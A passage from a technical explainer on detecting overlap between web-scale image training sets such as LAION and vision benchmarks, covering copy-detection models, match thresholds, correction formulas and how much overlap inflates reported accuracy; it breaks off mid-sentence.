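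The same test collection was used in a public contest, the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge. In one of its two tracks, entrants submitted a single embedding of 256 numbers for each picture. Yokoo (2021) won this track with the method described in *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction*. Another team scored higher but did not publish its full method. Yokoo trained on drastically altered pictures, including some with emoji on top, some pasted into other photographs and some with their pixels shuffled. As a last step, Yokoo found the ten pictures most similar to each query in a set that contained no copies, and subtracted a small fraction of their embeddings from the query's. For a photograph of a dragonfly, this removes part of what all dragonfly photographs have in common.

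Even this model missed 45% of the copies in the final round, at the threshold where 90% of its matches were right. The contest's pictures were deliberately hard to match, and most of the automatically altered ones had gone through several changes in a row, so the model should miss a smaller share of ordinary web copies.

The hardest copies to find in the contest were severe crops and pictures inserted into unrelated ones, according to *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022). A web page screenshot with a test image in one corner would be an example of the second kind. Teams in the other track could compare pairs of pictures region by region, and they did better on these copies. One of those teams found the original about half the time when only 6% to 12% of it remained in the copy. The false matches often showed the same object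 or face from a slightly different angle.

Pizzi and colleagues count two pictures as copies only if both come from the same original image. This excludes a second photograph taken two seconds later, which still counts as a near-duplicate in an overlap check. A copy-detection model trained on this definition learns to separate the two shots, so it may miss some near-duplicates of this kind. SSCD sometimes makes the opposite error and matches different photographs of the same landmark. It also does poorly on images that consist only of text, because its training taught it to ignore added words.

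### Three encoders and two thresholds

Ramos and colleagues went back to CLIP's embedding to search LAION, mainly because LAION had already computed it for every picture. They first tested how well it finds altered copies in Flickr30k, a collection of 31,783 photographs. They chose 5,000 of the photographs at random, altered them in various ways and checked whether the original came back as the nearest neighbour.

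They compared three encoders (networks that compute embeddings): CLIP, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels or captions. The alterations included flipping, rotating by 45 to 315 degrees, cropping 20 to 100 pixels from every side, blurring, adding noise, shrinking, and recolouring in grey, red, green, blue or inverted colours.

DINOv2, CLIP and the ResNet all found the original every time when the pictures were unaltered. DINOv2 was the most reliable on recoloured pictures but did poorly on rotated and cropped ones. CLIP did well on crops, horizontal flips, noise and shrinking, and it beat the ResNet on recolouring. Ramos and colleagues chose CLIP because cropping and similar changes are the most common when pictures spread from one dataset to another.

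For altered copies, CLIP usually ranked the right picture first, but with a similarity too low to count as a match. Ramos and colleagues used thresholds of 0.98 for identical pictures and 0.95 for near-identical ones. All the unaltered copies passed both, while 8% of the altered copies reached 0.98 and 16% reached 0.95. Ramos and colleagues therefore describe their overlap counts as conservative. The share of real copies that reach 0.95 is probably higher than 16%, because many of the alterations were harsher than the edits a blog would make to a photograph.

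The high thresholds were meant to avoid false matches. In a test of about 159 million non-matching pairs, none reached 0.98 and at most 33 reached 0.95. But by the rule of three used earlier for searches with no hits, zero errors in 159 million pairs is still consistent with an error rate as high as about 2 in 100 million. At that rate, comparing one test image with 407 million LAION pictures would produce about 8 false matches.

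The real rate must be far lower, since most test images had no match in LAION. But one false match in 20 billion pairs would give 2% of the test images a false match, and a test on Flickr30k is much too small to detect an error that rare. The only way to find out how many of the LAION matches are genuine is to check them directly.

### Overlap between LAION and five benchmarks

With these thresholds, Ramos and colleagues found matches in LAION-400M for every benchmark they tried.

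| Benchmark | Test images with a match in LAION-400M |
|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 9.60% |
| ImageNet | 4.64% |
| COCO | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% |

OpenImages and COCO are collections of everyday photographs for training and testing object recognition, and COCO also includes captions. TextCaps takes its pictures from OpenImages, so its high rate is not an independent finding. All five benchmarks get their test photographs from Flickr, directly or through OpenImages, but the highest overlap rate is about six times the lowest, so the source of a benchmark's pictures is not enough to predict its rate.

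Most of the matches were near-identical rather than identical. Among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 2,281 had a match at 0.95 or more, and only 271 reached 0.98. Ramos and colleagues report that the near-identical pairs often show the same person or object in a different pose. Some will be two shots from one session and others just similar images, and the published rate combines the two.

The same method also found overlap between the smaller datasets. About 1.5% of COCO's test and validation images had an identical match in OpenImages' training images. Such overlap can affect a model that never trained on a web crawl.

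### A threshold for deleting and a threshold for counting

Match thresholds vary a great deal from one detector to another, and they can't be carried over.

| Detector | Match threshold | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.98 for identical, 0.95 for near-identical | Ramos and colleagues |
| SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP | 0.97 | the audit of caption graders by Zhang and colleagues |
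| SSCD | 0.8 | *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), on a Vietnamese image-text model |
| Yokoo's model | 0.604 | *DataComp* |

A similarity of 0.6 is strong evidence of a copy in Yokoo's embedding, which places different pictures far apart. In CLIP's embedding, photographs of two different dragonflies could easily score above 0.6.

Other researchers have since borrowed the last threshold in the table. To keep test images out of CommonPool, the DataComp team ran Yokoo's model on every picture they had downloaded and removed those with a similarity above 0.604169 to any evaluation image. On data from the 2021 challenge, 90% of the matches at this threshold were right (the precision), and the model found 80% of the copies (the recall). CLIP reached the same precision at a threshold of 0.96, but found 2% of the copies.

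In a second test, the team hid altered benchmark images among 560,000 LAION pictures. They used changes that are common online, such as compression, mirroring, rotation and conversion to greyscale. Yokoo's model was better than CLIP at detecting almost all of them, except extreme stretching. To find most of the copies, CLIP had to flag more than twice as much data as Yokoo's model.

About 2.8% of the 16.8 billion or so pictures the team downloaded exceeded the threshold, which is some 470 million. Their evaluation sets contain about 700,000 images, judging by the size of a 20% sample they describe, so there are about 670 flagged pictures for each evaluation image. A large share of the flagged pictures were probably lookalikes rather than copies, because although a few evaluation images may well have thousands of copies on the web, the average is unlikely to be anywhere near 670.

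False matches hardly matter when cleaning a corpus. Each one removes a single training picture out of billions, while a missed copy leaves a test image in the training data, so it makes sense to set a low threshold and delete too much. In a count of overlap, however, every false match inflates the result.

The 90% precision doesn't apply when copies are rare, because false alarms then outnumber correct matches, as they can in membership inference tests. In the challenge, 10,000 of 50,000 queries had a copy. If the DataComp team's test had the same mix, 80% recall means 8,000 correct matches, and 90% precision means about 890 wrong ones, or 2.2% of the 40,000 queries without a copy. If the same network and threshold were used on 25,000 test images of which only 20 had a copy, the detector would find 16 of them and wrongly match 2.2% of the rest, about 550 images. Its precision would then be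 about 3%.

In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called CAFT on about 27 million web pictures with long captions and tested it on six benchmarks with 25,417 images in total. They searched the training data for these test images with Yokoo's model and DataComp's threshold, which gave 1,195 candidate pairs. They looked at the pairs, confirmed that 15 test images (0.06%) overlapped with the training data, and published the file names so that others can check them.

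One test image can appear in several pairs, so the number of pairs can exceed the number of images involved. If each of the 1,195 pairs had involved a different image, an audit without the visual check would have reported an overlap rate of 4.7%, about 80 times the confirmed rate. The error would have been smaller if the pairs were concentrated on a few images. Only a small fraction of the candidates passed the visual check, and one person could look at all 1,195 pairs in perhaps a day.

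A high match rate can also reflect real overlap. *ViCLIP-OT* used SSCD with a threshold of 0.8 to search a Vietnamese training set for test images from two benchmarks. It flagged 401 of the 558 test images in KTVIC (71.9%) and none in Crossmodal-3600. The second result is a rough control, since a detector that often mistakes lookalikes for copies would probably have flagged some of those images too. The control is imperfect because the pictures in KTVIC may resemble the training set more closely in subject and style. Even so, false matches are unlikely to explain most of the matches in KTVIC.

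In their audit of programs that grade captions, Zhang and colleagues counted a test sample as a near-duplicate only if its picture had a similarity of at least 0.97 to a training picture and its caption was the same, or almost the same, as one attached to that training picture. They reported this count as an upper limit, alongside the number of exact matches. A searcher who has the captions could likewise report two overlap rates, one for all copies and one for copies whose text names the right class.

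For an open corpus, the searcher can combine the detectors. CLIP embeddings are often already available, so the searcher can use them to shortlist, say, the 100 nearest neighbours of each test image, with no similarity threshold. The searcher then downloads only those pictures, uses a copy-detection model with a low threshold to compare them with the test images, and inspects the remaining matches. For 10,000 test images, this means downloading up to a million pictures instead of 400 million. This method misses copies that fall outside CLIP's top 100 or have dead links.

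### Correcting a measured rate

No detector finds every copy, and all of them return some lookalikes. If the searcher knows the precision and recall, a simple formula corrects for both:

true rate = measured rate × precision / recall

Multiplying by the precision removes the false matches, and dividing by the recall adds back the copies that the search missed. Both figures have to be calculated per test image, so that a test image with five matching pictures counts once.

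Suppose a search flags 600 of 10,000 test images, a measured rate of 6%. The searcher looks at a random 200 of the 600 and finds that 150 have a genuine copy, so the precision is 75%. To measure recall, the searcher takes 500 random pictures from the corpus, crops and recompresses them as a website might, and runs them as queries. The search returns the original above the threshold for 400 of them, or 80%. The corrected rate is

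0.06 × 0.75 / 0.80 = 5.6%

By the Wilson formula given earlier, the precision could be anywhere from 69% to 80%, which puts the corrected rate between 5.1% and 6.0%. Checking all 600 flagged images would remove this uncertainty.

The formula used earlier for public search engines, (hit rate − f) / (d − f), also works here, with d as the recall and f as the share of images without a copy that the search flags anyway. It is the better choice when the searcher has pictures that can't be in the corpus but has no way to check the matches by eye, for example because the links are dead. An f measured on one benchmark can be reused for another with similar pictures, unlike precision, which changes with the overlap rate.

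Recall is usually the weak point, since it depends on how people altered the copies, which nobody knows in advance. Woo and colleagues confirmed their 15 images by eye, so the final count's precision is close to 100%. The true number would be about 19 with the 80% recall that *DataComp* reports, or about 27 with the 55% that Yokoo measured in the contest's final round. The uncertainty doesn't matter here because the overlap rate is still only about 0.1%.

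The LAION search by Ramos and colleagues found 2,281 matches for ImageNet's validation images, a rate of 4.56%. Even if all the matches are genuine, the true rate depends heavily on how many of the copies in LAION were altered. If none were, the recall would be 100% and the true rate 4.56%. If all were altered in ways like those in the Flickr30k test, the recall would be 16% and the true rate 28.5%. If half were, the recall would be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 16% = 58%, and the true rate 7.9%. The published figure is consistent with all three rates, and if some matches are false, the true rate could be below 4.56%. A recall test with realistic crops and compression would narrow the range more than any refinement of the index.

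### The same images, three different rates

ImageNet's own training set is a good place to compare detectors, because several teams have searched it for the same 50,000 validation images.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) reported the earliest of the three counts in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, a study of training on 300 million images. They mention in passing that 890 validation images have a near-duplicate in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found 1,336 such images while preparing their pruning experiments, and Ramos and colleagues found 1,680.

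| Count by | Detector and threshold | Validation images matched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Not stated with the count | 890 | 1.78% |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16+, distance below 0.05 | 1,336 | 2.67% |
| Ramos and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32, similarity of 0.95 or more | 1,680 | 3.36% |

The highest rate is nearly twice the lowest, although neither set of pictures has changed since 2012. The second and third teams used practically the same threshold, since a distance below 0.05 is equivalent to a similarity above 0.95. But they used different versions of CLIP, which alone may account for the 344 extra matches.

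Ramos and colleagues classed 789 of the 1,680 matches as identical, which is close to Kisel and colleagues' pixel-based count of 797, so the detectors agree well on exact copies. They disagree about images that fall between exact copies and lookalikes. The other 891 matches make up 1.78% of the validation images. Sun and colleagues' figure is also 1.78%, but this is a coincidence, because their figure covers all the near-duplicates they found, while the 891 leave out the identical images.

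An overlap rate means little without its detector and threshold. A useful report gives the exact network, the threshold, the size of the corpus searched, and how many matches a person checked. Giving the rate at two or three thresholds also helps, because it shows readers how much the result depends on that choice.

The two teams' counts differ far more for LAION-400M. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found matches there for only 70 of ImageNet's validation images (0.14%), while Ramos and colleagues found matches for 2,281 (4.56%). That is a factor of 33, compared with a difference of a quarter on ImageNet's training set. Dead links can't explain the gap, since Mayilvahanan's team had 377 million of LAION's pictures and Ramos's team had embeddings for 407 million.

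The first search may have missed copies, as the single index that Ramos and colleagues abandoned would have done, but it did match 1,553 of ImageNet-Sketch's images to LAION, so it was not failing altogether. Many of the 2,281 matches may also be lookalikes. A corpus 300 times larger than ImageNet's training set contains far more lookalikes, and a network that gives slightly higher similarities to different pictures of the same object would score many of them above 0.95. Checking 100 of the 2,281 pairs by eye would largely settle the question. If 70 is close to the true number of copies, only about 3 of the 100 should be genuine.

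## Estimating how far the overlap moved the score

With a list of matched test images, a searcher can score the model separately on those images (the overlap subset) and on the rest (the clean subset). Even a wide gap between the two scores can barely change the benchmark's total score, because the matched images are few. Some audits report the gap and others report the change in the total, so their results can seem to conflict when they don't.

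### The formula and its ceiling

Accuracy on the whole benchmark is a weighted average of the accuracies on the two subsets. If f is the overlap rate, then

accuracy on all images = f × overlap accuracy + (1 − f) × clean accuracy

Inflation is the accuracy on all images minus the clean accuracy, so subtracting the clean accuracy from both sides gives

inflation = f × (overlap accuracy − clean accuracy)

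In the invented example used earlier, a model got 95% of the copied images right and 70% of the rest. The copied images made up a tenth of the test set, so they inflated the model's score by 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points.

Overlap accuracy can't exceed 100%, which puts a ceiling on the inflation:

inflation ≤ f × (1 − clean accuracy)

In the example, the ceiling is 3 points. A searcher who can't run the model doesn't know its clean accuracy, but can calculate the same limit from the overlap rate f and the published accuracy on all images, as f × (1 − accuracy on all images) / (1 − f). CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 52.6% on ImageNetV2. If its training data included 4% of ImageNetV2's images, the copies added at most 0.04 × 0.474 / 0.96, or 2.0 points.

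The same ceiling gives the minimum overlap rate that could explain a given gain. CLIP's ResNet-50 got 60.5% right on ImageNet-R, and the ImageNet-trained version got 35.1%. If CLIP would have scored no higher than 35.1% without copies, then copies could explain the 25.4-point lead only if the overlap rate was at least 25.4 / 64.9 = 39% and CLIP got every copied image right. For the 13.3-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch, the minimum is 17%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues matched about 3% of ImageNet-Sketch to LAION-400M. CLIP's own corpus may have contained more of it, but probably not five times as much. This argument covers only a copy's effect on the test image it duplicates. Similar images in the corpus can also raise accuracy on test images that have no copy.

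Inflation can be negative. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 30.2% of the 789 ImageNet validation images that have an identical training copy, and 81.2% of the others. The first figure is low mostly because the copies have conflicting labels. The formula gives an inflation of 0.0158 × (30.2 − 81.2), or −0.8 points.

### CLIP's own audit

Radford and colleagues made this calculation for CLIP on 35 datasets, and their method is a good model for other audits. They set a match threshold for each dataset by eye and used it to split the test images into the two subsets. They then measured the zero-shot accuracy of the largest ResNet CLIP model on each subset and on the whole dataset, and reported the inflation as their main result.

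The average overlap rate was 3.2%, and the median was 2.2%. Accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species, where the overlap rate was 12.1%. Country211, a benchmark for identifying the country where a photograph was taken, had the highest overlap rate, 21.5%, but gained only 0.2 points.

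Dividing the inflation by the overlap rate gives the gap between the subsets, which is about 5 points for Birdsnap and about 1 point for Country211. Radford and colleagues found that the captions of the Country211 duplicates often did not mention where the photograph was taken, so CLIP had often trained on the picture without the answer.

Some of these gaps could be luck, so the CLIP paper uses a binomial test on each overlap subset. Suppose a model gets 70% of the clean images right and 78 of 100 overlapping ones. A model with a 70% chance on every image would get 78 or more right about 5% of the time, so one such result is weak evidence. Among the 26 datasets with some overlap, one or two would fall below the 5% threshold by chance. A Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Only two of the seven accuracy shifts above 0.1 percentage points were still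 significant after the correction.

As a second check, the CLIP paper reports 99.5% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which give the range of true accuracies consistent with the number of correct answers. For five datasets, the interval ruled out equal accuracy on the overlapping and non-overlapping images. On two of those five, CLIP did worse on the overlapping images.

Tests on small subsets can miss real differences in accuracy, but here the missed differences have little effect on the overall score. At the median overlap rate of 2.2%, a benchmark of 10,000 images has an overlap subset of 220. If accuracy on the clean images is 70%, the test will often miss a 5-point increase on the overlapping images. That increase would inflate the overall score by only about 0.1 points.

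Even a significant gap doesn't prove that training on copies caused it. On Kinetics-700, CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the overlap subset because many of the matches were black frames. Radford and colleagues suspected subtler differences between the overlapping images and the rest in other datasets, and noted that such differences could also hide a real effect of training on copies.

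The detector also missed an unknown number of copies, which lowers the estimate by making f too small and by raising the accuracy of the supposedly clean subset. If it found only half of Birdsnap's copies, and the missed ones raised accuracy as much as the others, the true inflation would be about 1.4 points instead of 0.6.

Radford and colleagues point out that false matches make the effect of overlap look too small. False matches do narrow the gap between the subsets, but they also raise the overlap rate in proportion, so the estimated inflation stays the same as long as the lookalikes are of average difficulty.

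Earlier checks had reached similar conclusions. In 2017, Sun and colleagues trained networks on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million automatically labeled images, and tested them on tasks such as finding objects and locating people's joints. In every experiment, they also removed near-duplicates of training images from the test sets, and found no significant difference in the results. Overlap was less likely to raise their scores than CLIP's, since a label such as "flower" doesn't tell a network where the flower is in the picture.

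### A 14-point gap and a 0.64-point total

Ramos and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that overlap has a "pronounced effect" on evaluation. They matched 2,281 ImageNet validation images to LAION-400M and tested an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION. The model classified 67.65% of the matched images correctly and 53.54% of the rest, a gap of 14.11 points.

The overlap rate is 2,281 / 50,000 = 4.56%, so the inflation is 0.0456 × 14.11 = 0.64 points. Subtracting the clean accuracy from the accuracy on all images gives the same result, 54.18 − 53.54 = 0.64. That is about 322 more correct answers out of 50,000 than the model would get at its clean accuracy.

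| Model and benchmark | Overlap rate | Gap between subsets | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on Country211 | 21.5% | about 1 point | 0.2 points |
| CLIP on Birdsnap | 12.1% | about 5 points | 0.6 points |
| OpenCLIP on ImageNet, identical matches only | 0.54% | 6.0 points | 0.03 points |
| OpenCLIP on ImageNet, all matches | 4.56% | 14.1 points | 0.64 points |

In both audits, therefore, the overlap moves the total score by well under a point. Radford and colleagues emphasise the total, while Ramos and colleagues emphasise the gap. The total is what matters for a published accuracy figure, but a shift of 0.64 points can still change the order of two models with nearly equal scores if only one of them trained on the copies.

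The paper's table misprints the number of unmatched images as 2,281, which is the number of matched ones. The correct number is 50,000 − 2,281 = 47,719. Weighting the two accuracies by 2,281 and 47,719 gives exactly the published 54.18%, so the accuracies are consistent.

The 0.64-point figure assumes that the search found the right images. If only the 70 matches that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found are genuine, the inflation is at most 0.06 points. If the search missed many altered copies and the true overlap rate is 7.9%, one of the possibilities worked out earlier, the inflation is about 1.2 points. In the extreme case of 28.5%, it would be 5.4 points. The last two figures assume that the missed copies helped as much as the matched ones seem to have.

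Ramos and colleagues also tested the model on Flickr30k retrieval, in which it had to find a photograph's caption among 31,783 captions. They drew 200 photographs at random from each subset, repeated this ten times, and averaged the results.

| Photographs | Right caption ranked first | Right caption in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Identical match in LAION | 45.55% | 79.20% |
| No identical match | 36.00% | 66.15% |
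| Identical or near-identical match | 34.90% | 68.25% |
| No match of either kind | 33.05% | 63.75% |

Only 1.81% of Flickr30k's photographs had a match. Even if the overlap raised the score on those photographs by 13.05 points, the largest gap in the table, the overall score would rise by 0.24 points.

Results varied less from draw to draw for the matched photographs, and Ramos and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was familiar with them. A simpler explanation is that the ten draws of 200 shared many of the same pictures, since there were at most about 575 matched photographs to draw from, and fewer with an identical match. The repeated pictures make the results for the matched photographs look more precise than they are.

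### Matched images may be easier

All these calculations assume that copying causes the gap between the subsets, but the matched pictures may be easier for any model. People repost clear photographs of a single object more often than cluttered ones, and LAION's filter favours pictures that clearly match their captions. A LAION-trained model will probably do well on such pictures whether or not they were in its training data.

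Ramos and colleagues' results suggest that difficulty explains part of their gap. The model was right on 60.1% of the 271 images with an identical match, and their figures imply that it was right on about 69% of the 2,010 with only a near-identical match. The difference of more than 8 points is 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the gap came from memorising copies, identical copies should help at least as much as altered ones. A test image with many lookalikes in LAION probably shows a common object from the usual angle, which makes it easy. Some of the images with identical matches may also have been unusually hard, for example because they show two objects.

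As a control, Ramos and colleagues scored the model on 2,281 validation images chosen at random. It got 54.84% right, close to its overall accuracy. They took the contrast with 67.65% on the matched images as strong evidence that the model had benefited from the copies. But a random subset has the same mix of easy and hard images as the whole benchmark, so the control shows how much a score on 2,281 images varies by chance and doesn't measure how hard the matched images are.

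A better control is a model that never trained on the corpus. It gets the same two subsets, and since it can't have memorised the copies, its gap shows how much easier the matched images are. The corrected formula is

inflation = f × (exposed model's gap − unexposed model's gap)

If an unexposed model had a 9-point gap (an invented figure) on the same ImageNet subsets, copying would account for 14.1 − 9 = 5.1 points per matched image. The inflation would be 0.0456 × 5.1 = 0.23 points instead of 0.64.

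The control shouldn't be another web-trained model, because its corpus may contain the same pictures. A classifier trained only on ImageNet is a reasonable choice for LAION matches, but the searcher should first drop the 1,680 validation images that have a match in ImageNet's training set. The two models should also have similar overall accuracy, because accuracy limits the size of the gap. A model that gets 90% of the clean images right can score at most 10 points higher on the matched ones, however easy they are. Any gap that remains after the correction may come partly from similar images in the corpus rather than copies.

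### What an unexposed model revealed in medical benchmarks

Xu, Wu and Ryu used a control of this kind in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (2026). They studied models that answer questions about medical images, and compared the images in SLAKE, one of the benchmarks, with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. They believe nearly every open training mix that includes biomedical data contains these figures.

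The less strict of the two image encoders flagged 19.8% of SLAKE's images. On inspection, at most one of the 20 images flagged by either encoder was a copy. The other 19 showed the same kind of scan from the same angle as their matches, but of a different patient.

They then compared the 247 questions about flagged images with the other 814. They measured the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that each model assigned to the correct answer, rather than accuracy. As a control, they used BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical question sets.

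| Model | Flagged minus unflagged questions |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.27 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | +0.03 |
| BLIP-2 (unexposed) | +0.03 |
| InternVL3 | −0.14 |
| CheXagent | −0.22 |

A difference of +0.27 means that the model gave each token of the correct answer about 31% more probability on the flagged questions. A difference of this size isn't enough to show an effect of overlap, because CheXagent, a model for chest X-rays, differs by almost as much in the other direction, and LLaVA-OneVision has the same gap as BLIP-2. The differences for the four exposed models average −0.015. Xu and colleagues conclude that any advantage from the overlap is smaller than the ordinary variation between models. Almost none of the matches were copies, so the result is weak evidence about how real copies would affect the score.

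Another of their tests shows more clearly how a difference in difficulty can be mistaken for evidence of copying. They looked for questions that were suspiciously easy for one model compared with the others. The test flagged about 24% of SLAKE's questions for CheXagent and about the same share for LLaVA-OneVision, and the 25 easiest were the same for both. Xu and colleagues first took this as a sign that the two models had trained on the same data. They withdrew that explanation after adding BLIP-2, which had almost the same share of flagged questions and the same top 25. The flagged questions all had short, fixed answers such as "yes" or "no", which are easy for these three models with or without special training.

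Comparison with an unexposed model can also strengthen a suspicion. Xu and colleagues tested whether models assigned higher probability to a benchmark's questions and answers in their published order than in 10,000 random orders, which would suggest training on the published file. All five medical and general models showed this pattern on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, but BLIP-2 did not. On PathVQA, both LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2 showed it, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the way the benchmark groups its questions.

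### Re-scoring CLIP without the matches

Wang and colleagues, who made the Google Images probe, criticised CLIP's audit for assuming that the overlapping images are like the rest of the test set. They re-scored CLIP after removing test images that resembled pictures in YFCC100M, the Flickr collection that supplied part of CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. They concluded that overlap had helped CLIP on the unaltered photographs.

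Removing the matches leaves the clean subset, so the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 is the inflation in the formula above. This estimate has the same weakness as the one in CLIP's audit. If the removed images were easier than average, every model's accuracy would fall, even that of a model not trained on YFCC100M. Wang and colleagues don't report re-scoring such a model, though this would have been simple because they had already tested ImageNet-trained networks on both benchmarks.

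The rise on Stylized ImageNet suggests that the difficulty of the removed images matters. Removing copies that had helped CLIP would lower its score, so a rise means that CLIP had done worse than average on the removed images. Misleading captions could cause this, but a simpler explanation is that these repainted pictures were hard to recognise. If the removed images differed in difficulty from the rest on this benchmark, they may well have differed on the other too.

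The matches are doubtful too. Wang and colleagues found them with one of CLIP's own image encoders, a method that OpenAI had tried and abandoned. Even if an image in YFCC100M is a genuine copy, CLIP probably didn't train on that copy, since OpenAI used only about 15% of the collection.

Re-scoring a model to test its robustness also requires cleaning both test sets, because effective robustness depends on both scores. Suppose that cleaning lowers a model's ImageNet accuracy by 0.64 points and its ImageNetV2 accuracy by 0.5. The trend line for ImageNetV2 has a slope of 1.11, so the model's predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy falls by 0.71 points. Its effective robustness rises by 0.2 points, although its accuracy fell on both sets.

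### Cleaning the test set

Ramos and colleagues recommend removing matched images from the training data where possible and from the test set otherwise. Cleaning the test set takes much less computation because it requires no training. Models being compared should all be scored on the same images, which means removing every image that has a match in any of their training sets. If each model were scored on its own clean subset, one could gain an advantage just because the images removed for it were harder.

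The cleaned benchmark is smaller and may be harder than the original, so its scores can't be compared with older ones. Replacing the removed images, as Barz and Denzler did for CIFAR, keeps the size the same but can still change the difficulty. Reporting accuracy on all images alongside accuracy on the clean subset preserves the comparison with older scores.

### Removing the matches and retraining

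Retraining without the matched pictures avoids differences in difficulty between test images, because both models are tested on the same ones. Radford and colleagues decided against it for CLIP because they would have had to know in advance every benchmark anyone might use, and each new one would have required another expensive training run. They cite an earlier study by Kolesnikov and colleagues that compared retraining with splitting the test set and found little difference.

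Retraining without the overlapping images is feasible for smaller models. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) combined more than 200 public datasets into a training set of 24 million samples for models that answer questions about images. They searched its 17 million images for matches with the test images of 66 benchmarks, using Meta's copy-detection model, SSCD, and a similarity threshold of 0.95. They ran the same search on three older training sets. Then they trained a 460-million-parameter model on each set, with and without the flagged images, and compared the average scores on 11 benchmarks.

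| Training set | Training images flagged | Average score | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineVision | 1.02% | 49.6% | 1.6 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.15% | 35.9% | 2.7 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 2.29% | 44.6% | 3.7 points |
| The Cauldron | 3.05% | 38.9% | 2.8 points |

The percentages in the second column are shares of the training images, not the test images, so they can't be used in the inflation formula. They also make FineVision look cleaner than it is. FineVision is by far the largest set, and 1.02% of its 17.3 million images is about 176,000 flagged images, more than in any of the other three sets. The important number for a benchmark is how many of its test images have a copy in the training set, and a large training set can contain copies of many of them even if only a small percentage of its images are flagged.

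The drops are several times larger than the inflation in the CLIP and LAION audits, probably partly because of the text paired with the images. Web captions often have nothing to do with the test question, but these training sets consist largely of questions and answers about the pictures, and some come from the same sources as the benchmarks. A model that trains on a copied chart may also train on a question very similar to the one in the test.

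Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Wiedmann and colleagues show false matches just above their threshold, such as charts made from the same template with different numbers. Removing these also removes legitimate training examples of that kind of chart. To separate this effect from memorisation, one could train another model after removing the same number of unflagged images of the same kinds, but they don't describe doing this. Their threshold also missed some copies, including hand drawings that scored just below it.

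The comparison between training sets is more reliable than the size of any single drop. FineVision's lead over Cambrian-7M, the next best set, grows from about 5 points to about 7 when the flagged images are removed from both, so overlap can't explain why FineVision does better. Wiedmann and colleagues released FineVision with the flagged images still in it, because a match at their threshold does not prove that a picture is a copy. They also published the SSCD embeddings of all 66 benchmarks, so anyone assembling a training set can check it for these test images before training a model.

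## Testing whether robustness survives without similar images

Too few test images have a copy in the training data for copies to explain most of CLIP's robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted near-duplicates of images from several benchmarks in LAION-400M. Applying the ceiling formula from the previous section to their counts gives the most that copies could have added to the score of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The last column of the table shows that model's lead over a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet.

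| Benchmark | Images with a near-duplicate | Most that copies could add | CLIP | ResNet-101 | CLIP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.1% | 1.6 points | 49.4% | 27.6% | 21.8 points |
| ImageNet-R | 1.0% | 0.3 points | 73.5% | 39.8% | 33.7 points |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07% | 0.1 points | 21.6% | 4.5% | 17.2 points |
| ObjectNet | 0% | 0 points | 43.9% | 36.6% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24% | 0.1 points | 55.1% | 65.6% | −10.4 points |

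The search probably missed some copies, but it would have to have missed about nine out of ten for copies alone to explain CLIP's lead on ImageNet-Sketch. Using ResNet-101 as the baseline doesn't matter much. When Wang and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained network of the same design as this CLIP model, it got 32.6% of the sketches right, which still leaves CLIP 17 points ahead.

A duplicate audit doesn't count similar images, such as other sketches of goldfish. Several groups have tested how much these images matter by retraining CLIP on modified data.

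### Accuracy rises with similarity

Mayilvahanan and colleagues first found the nearest LAION image to each test image, using cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings. The LAION-trained model classified 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the similarity was close to 1. The trend was the same for ImageNet-R and ImageNet's validation images.

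Copies can't explain this trend, because it covers the whole range of similarity. Pictures that are only similar could be helping with most of the sketches. But the sketches with close neighbours, like the matched images in the previous section, may simply be easier.

### Removing near, far and random pictures

To find out whether similar pictures cause the higher accuracy, the researchers removed 50, 100 or 150 million of the 199 million pictures in LAION-200M, their deduplicated version of LAION-400M, and trained a new CLIP model on each remaining set. They chose which pictures to remove in three ways. "Near-pruning" removed the pictures most similar to a benchmark first, "far-pruning" removed the least similar first, and random pruning ignored similarity.

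Near-pruning lowered accuracy much faster than random pruning, while far-pruning did little harm. A model trained on the 100 million images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch classified 50.2% of the sketches correctly, compared with 48.6% for a model trained on all of LAION-200M. A model trained on 100 million images selected by a general deduplication method that ignores the benchmarks scored 41.7%.

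The pictures that near-pruning removes from LAION are not simply its best ones, which would help with any task. The researchers checked this on two benchmarks of digits, one handwritten and one from photographs of house numbers, and in several cases near-pruning improved accuracy instead of lowering it.

Still, this kind of pruning removes too much to settle the question. Cutting a quarter or more of the corpus takes out most images that resemble ImageNet at all, including ordinary photographs of goldfish. Near-pruning for one benchmark also lowered accuracy on the others.

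### The similarity gap

In a more precise experiment, the researchers removed only the pictures that give LAION an advantage over ImageNet. This made LAION as unlike the test sketches as ImageNet is, by a measure they call the similarity gap.

For a test image t and a training set D, let

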